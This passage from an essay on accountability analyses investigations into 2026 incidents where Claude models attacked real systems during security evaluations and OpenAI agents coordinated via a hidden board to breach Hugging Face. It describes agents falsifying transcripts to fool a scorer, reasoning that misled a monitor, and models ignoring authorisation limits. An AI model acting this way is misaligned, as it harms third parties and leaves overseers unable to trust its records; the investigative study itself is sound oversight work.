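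Firms can also rearrange their work to suit the rule. An insurer worried about the SCHUFA ruling might tell employees to overturn a few refusals each week to appear to rely less on the score. An insurer worried about a rule like Article 8 could write criteria that always name a junior employee, who might then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Chang also notes that a company that publishes a model for anyone to run is not an agent of the employers who use the model, because nobody has delegated anything to the company. An employer could therefore replace a vendor's service with such a model, leaving a rejected applicant with one fewer company to sue.

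Liability can make evidence harder to obtain. The magistrate judge in the Workday case ruled that the company could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues at Duane Morris, a firm that publishes guidance for employers, therefore recommend that companies arrange their bias tests under legal counsel. A company that follows this advice may learn that its software is unfair without the people affected seeing the results.

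Courts can resist some of these tactics by looking at what a step does rather than what the firm calls it, as the CJEU and Judge Lin both did. This creates uncertainty, because a company may not learn that it made the decision until years later. Criteria written in advance avoid that uncertainty but are much easier to manipulate. A regulator could combine the two approaches by having the firm name a decision-maker beforehand and letting a court reject the choice if that person had no real power over the outcome.

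For the insurance claim, I would name the manager who can change the threshold, change the suppliers and change how many refusals each employee has to approve. That manager may never have seen this claim, so a rule that locates the decision in one of the five steps would leave them out.

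## How two investigations reconstructed incidents at AI laboratories

In 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic investigated its own incidents, while OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. The investigators had much of the evidence an auditor could ask for, including the models' reasoning text and, at Anthropic, the models themselves. Even so, Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks, and METR had to go back to OpenAI twice for more data.

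### Anthropic's first account

Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Some models attacked real systems.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and gives it tools. In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want.

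This explanation relied heavily on what the models had believed. The report stated as fact that one model thought a real online service was part of the simulation, but the evidence was mainly that the model had written this. The report also described "cautious optimism" about the behaviour of the newest of the three models, an internal research model that stopped its attack after recognising a real company, though Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

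The operational failure was a cause, since the models could not have reached real systems from a sealed environment. But that doesn't show whether the models' own choices were also at fault.

### A wider search and a different explanation

By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to operational security and to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a full assessment that called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. The company also conceded that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude said.

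The July search had also missed an incident. It covered the runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access, but an AI-assisted search had failed to identify all of them. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found another set of such runs, which contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. How Anthropic had chosen the 141,006 transcripts in the July total mattered more than how many there were.

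The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. A company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the transcript by then. In October, Anthropic reported another unintended action by one of its models, which it had detected about two months late.

### Four ways to test an explanation

The September assessment used four methods.

| Method | What the researchers did | Limitations Anthropic gave |
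|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Read each action alongside the reasoning text before it | Models don't write down everything they are thinking |
| Follow-up questions | Cut off the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question and sampled the model's answer | The wording of the question affects the answer, and the model's answers may be biased |
| Resampling | Edited the transcript, let the model continue from there, and had another model judge what it did | The edits and simulated tool results are imperfect, and earlier bad behaviour remains in the transcript |
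| Interpretability | Turned activations into written descriptions or into scores for single words | The descriptions can be invented, and single words are hard to interpret |

Anthropic trusts the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience interpreting their results. This preference is slightly surprising after the mistake in July, since both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. Resampling, a form of counterfactual replay, doesn't require the model to do either.

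The researchers also used language models to classify most of the results, and could not check every classification by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a model that is too strict or too lenient will probably make similar errors in both conditions.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions and affected several outside organisations while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, researchers showed separate copies of it each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, which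 Anthropic gives as about 1% of actions. That percentage implies a total of roughly 270 actions, so it presumably refers to a subset of the nearly 1,900.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model was working on its task and ignored the question of what was real in 27% of cases. The original had also been told that it had no internet access, which it could reasonably take into account. A better sign of bias is that the original described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases.

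The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, because it spent part of its run testing whether the internet it had reached was real. During that period, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece interpreted 66% as real.

Resampling showed that the stated belief had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. The researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its harmful plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%.

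When the edit was more explicit, with a line in the tool output stating that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route. In 22% of continuations, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model therefore seems to have responded to whether its target was real, but to have stopped only when the evidence was nearly conclusive. This is good evidence that the model was reckless, but weaker evidence that it was lying about what it believed.

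The model's answers also depended on when the researchers asked. They paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it carried out the plan, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero. An investigator who questioned the model only when the harm occurred would have found that it seemed convinced it was in a simulation.

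Reminders showed a similar pattern. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task came immediately before its next turn, but only 40% of the time when the same message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum. If so, the model remade the decision to continue at every turn, with less and less attention to the reasons against it.

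Anthropic found only weak evidence of a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state. In its reasoning for 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated, but for 44 of these (19%), the description of its activations suggested that the environment was real. Words expressing uncertainty were also slightly more active than in a matched comparison.

Besides failing to reveal the problem, the reasoning text misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as causing no real harm. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Auditors therefore have good reason to look at the actions first, but they would also miss things if they ignored the reasoning altogether. In the research model's incident, the same monitor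 would probably have detected nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

### Similar incidents with different causes

The four incidents looked alike from outside, but Claude Opus 4.7 acted for a different reason. It attacked a company whose name was almost identical to its fictional target's. When asked follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Researchers edited its transcript to test which of these beliefs affected its behaviour.

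| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

When the notice was included, nearly all the actions the model still took only read information. More evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model already accepted that it was, but evidence about authority made a large difference. The original instructions did not state which systems were part of the exercise, so one could reasonably place part of the fault there, although the model also hardly ever questioned whether it had permission.

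The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was unusual. When researchers restarted the run from that point, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten turns, the model would have needed about 120 turns to reach a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

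Recognising the company still made the model more likely to stop. When the researchers substituted a fictitious company, the model never stopped within ten turns. In another test, they told the model it could end the exercise without penalty if something had broken, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing contact with its original target. So the lack of an accepted way to quit may have contributed more to this incident than how the model interpreted the evidence.

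In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and issued a command to end the task, but the misconfigured harness did not carry it out. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run. It also gained access to an outside organisation's system and almost never considered that the system might be unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic has investigated this incident in less depth. An auditor who began with the first harmful action would miss the model's earlier decision to stop and the fault that prevented it from taking effect.

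### How isolated agents came to act together

The OpenAI incident involved far more agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

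OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them nevertheless found a place to leave messages, which METR calls a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reconstructed the main steps:

1. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on the board.
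2. On 9 July, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget took over the first one's notes. It began assigning work to others, mostly on ways to trick the software that would score them.
3. On 10 July, some agents began looking for useful information at Hugging Face.
4. On 11 July, one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced the method and shared it. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join in.

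It is hard to pick one of these steps as the decision to attack. Without the first message, the agents might have used another board that had already been active for about five hours. The second agent was an important organiser, responsible for roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, but it was not a main coordinator of the attack. The agent that shared the method made mass participation possible but did not order anyone to take part.

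METR had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest period. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring software or access to it, and only 25 as having a direct assignment or following a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, but most agents seem to have joined because they saw others doing something that might help, not because anyone told them to. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

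This differs from the diffuse causation that Reid and colleagues describe, in which each action is reasonable on its own. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, so an investigator could fault each of those agents even without finding a single decisive step.

The agents also developed working habits, rather as Hutchins's navigation team did. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board because the main list had become too long, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others adopted it. Unlike Hutchins, who had no record of his navigators' thoughts, METR had the agents' reasoning, so it could see the second agent consider introducing a new convention and a later agent decide to copy it. Even with that record, the second agent's proposal explains how the habit began but not why it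 spread.

Some of the agents' habits resembled formal authority, such as asking one another to approve, delay or veto risky actions. In one case, an agent proposed emailing a real researcher, another vetoed it on ethical grounds, and the first complied. In another, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a plan and then took their silence as permission. A log of that exchange would show a consultation with no objections, much as the log of the insurance claim shows an approval.

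Humans had also made an earlier decision to restart evaluations that OpenAI had paused. In early July, OpenAI paused some evaluations and opened a security investigation because heavy activity by agents had caused an outage. It approved restarting the evaluations on 7 July. Whether that approval was reasonable may be the most important question for anyone assessing OpenAI's responsibility, but the agreed scope of METR's inquiry excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

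OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR similarly estimated that the prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR did not try to confirm the report's claims.

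### How far METR could trust the transcripts

The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their transcripts because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scoring model would read the transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI had no such check in place.

METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In these calls, the recorded command or its output differed from what had actually happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, such as replacing an output with a word like "spoof", so the figure doesn't mean that 7% of the recorded actions were false.

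The figure may still be too low. METR's automated search missed several falsified transcripts that the investigators knew about, and more careful falsification would be harder to detect. METR found no case before 13 July of an agent successfully altering earlier entries in its transcript, but could not rule this out.

METR uncovered the falsified records of actions partly by reading the agents' reasoning. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and they often discussed it openly, seemingly not expecting the imagined scorer to read their reasoning. In Anthropic's investigation, the actions showed that the reasoning was unreliable, so an auditor can't assume that one kind of record is always safer to trust.

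Missing records were a larger problem at first. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25%.

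OpenAI then provided a much larger set, which it had selected by searching for agents that used the board. METR traced 93 of 100 new messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely source. It concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

This test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An insurer could run a similar test by picking refusal letters at random from its postal records and checking whether each one has a complete trace.

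The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, assuming that each step between those moments took equally long. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. The estimates were mostly accurate, but an auditor should be wary of any conclusion that depends on a difference of a few minutes.

METR's biggest concern was its reliance on AI agents to read the transcripts. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had six days on site, and most transcripts were extremely long, so they handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and sometimes made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

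The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a clearly deceptive act without making the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR said it could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis, though it found no specific case. The investigators could not have covered the material in six days without such help, so it is fairer to compare their analysis with a much smaller human investigation, which might have been more reliable but could have missed the large joint projects entirely.

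### Putting the five questions to both inquiries

METR's records were unusually good evidence of coordination because METR could use the board and the transcripts together to identify which agent wrote a message and which agents read it. The board alone would have been less reliable, since anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Anthropic's incidents each involved a model working alone. Coordination failed between Anthropic and Irregular, and the models' transcripts could show only the result of that failure.

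Anthropic was much better placed than METR to separate the information a model used from what it merely had available, because it could change one piece of evidence and see whether the model acted differently. METR could not do this for the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. METR's account of the agents' motives therefore depends largely on what they wrote, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. The agents' openness about cheating makes their reasoning more believable, but it doesn't show which of their stated reasons influenced their actions.

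The apparent audience also affected the models' answers. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when the researchers asked an ordinary follow-up question, and 27% of the time when they described the answer as a private note. The effect of training is harder to see. Anthropic disclosed in its August post that it, like Google, had accidentally trained on models' reasoning text, in a fraction of its training runs. An auditor would want to know whether this affected any of the models in the four incidents.

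METR admits it considered that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions.

Outsiders can check only part of either account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to quote 30 publicly, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

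METR's later work at Anthropic did not examine the incidents, but it shows how much investigators' access can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own risk report to work from. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigators saw much more, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help its competitors. Readers can learn METR's conclusions and that important evidence exists, but they must trust METR's reading of that evidence.

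For the Claude incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information. This could be a much stronger check on the September assessment, in which Anthropic investigated its own models.

On the last of the five questions, both investigations were able to describe decisions that formed gradually. METR charted how activity on the board shifted towards the attack over several days, and Anthropic tracked how Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible harm.

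Anthropic also examined a choice that, like the insurer's threshold, was made before the run began. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. It chose the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause. In a later test, a model trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.
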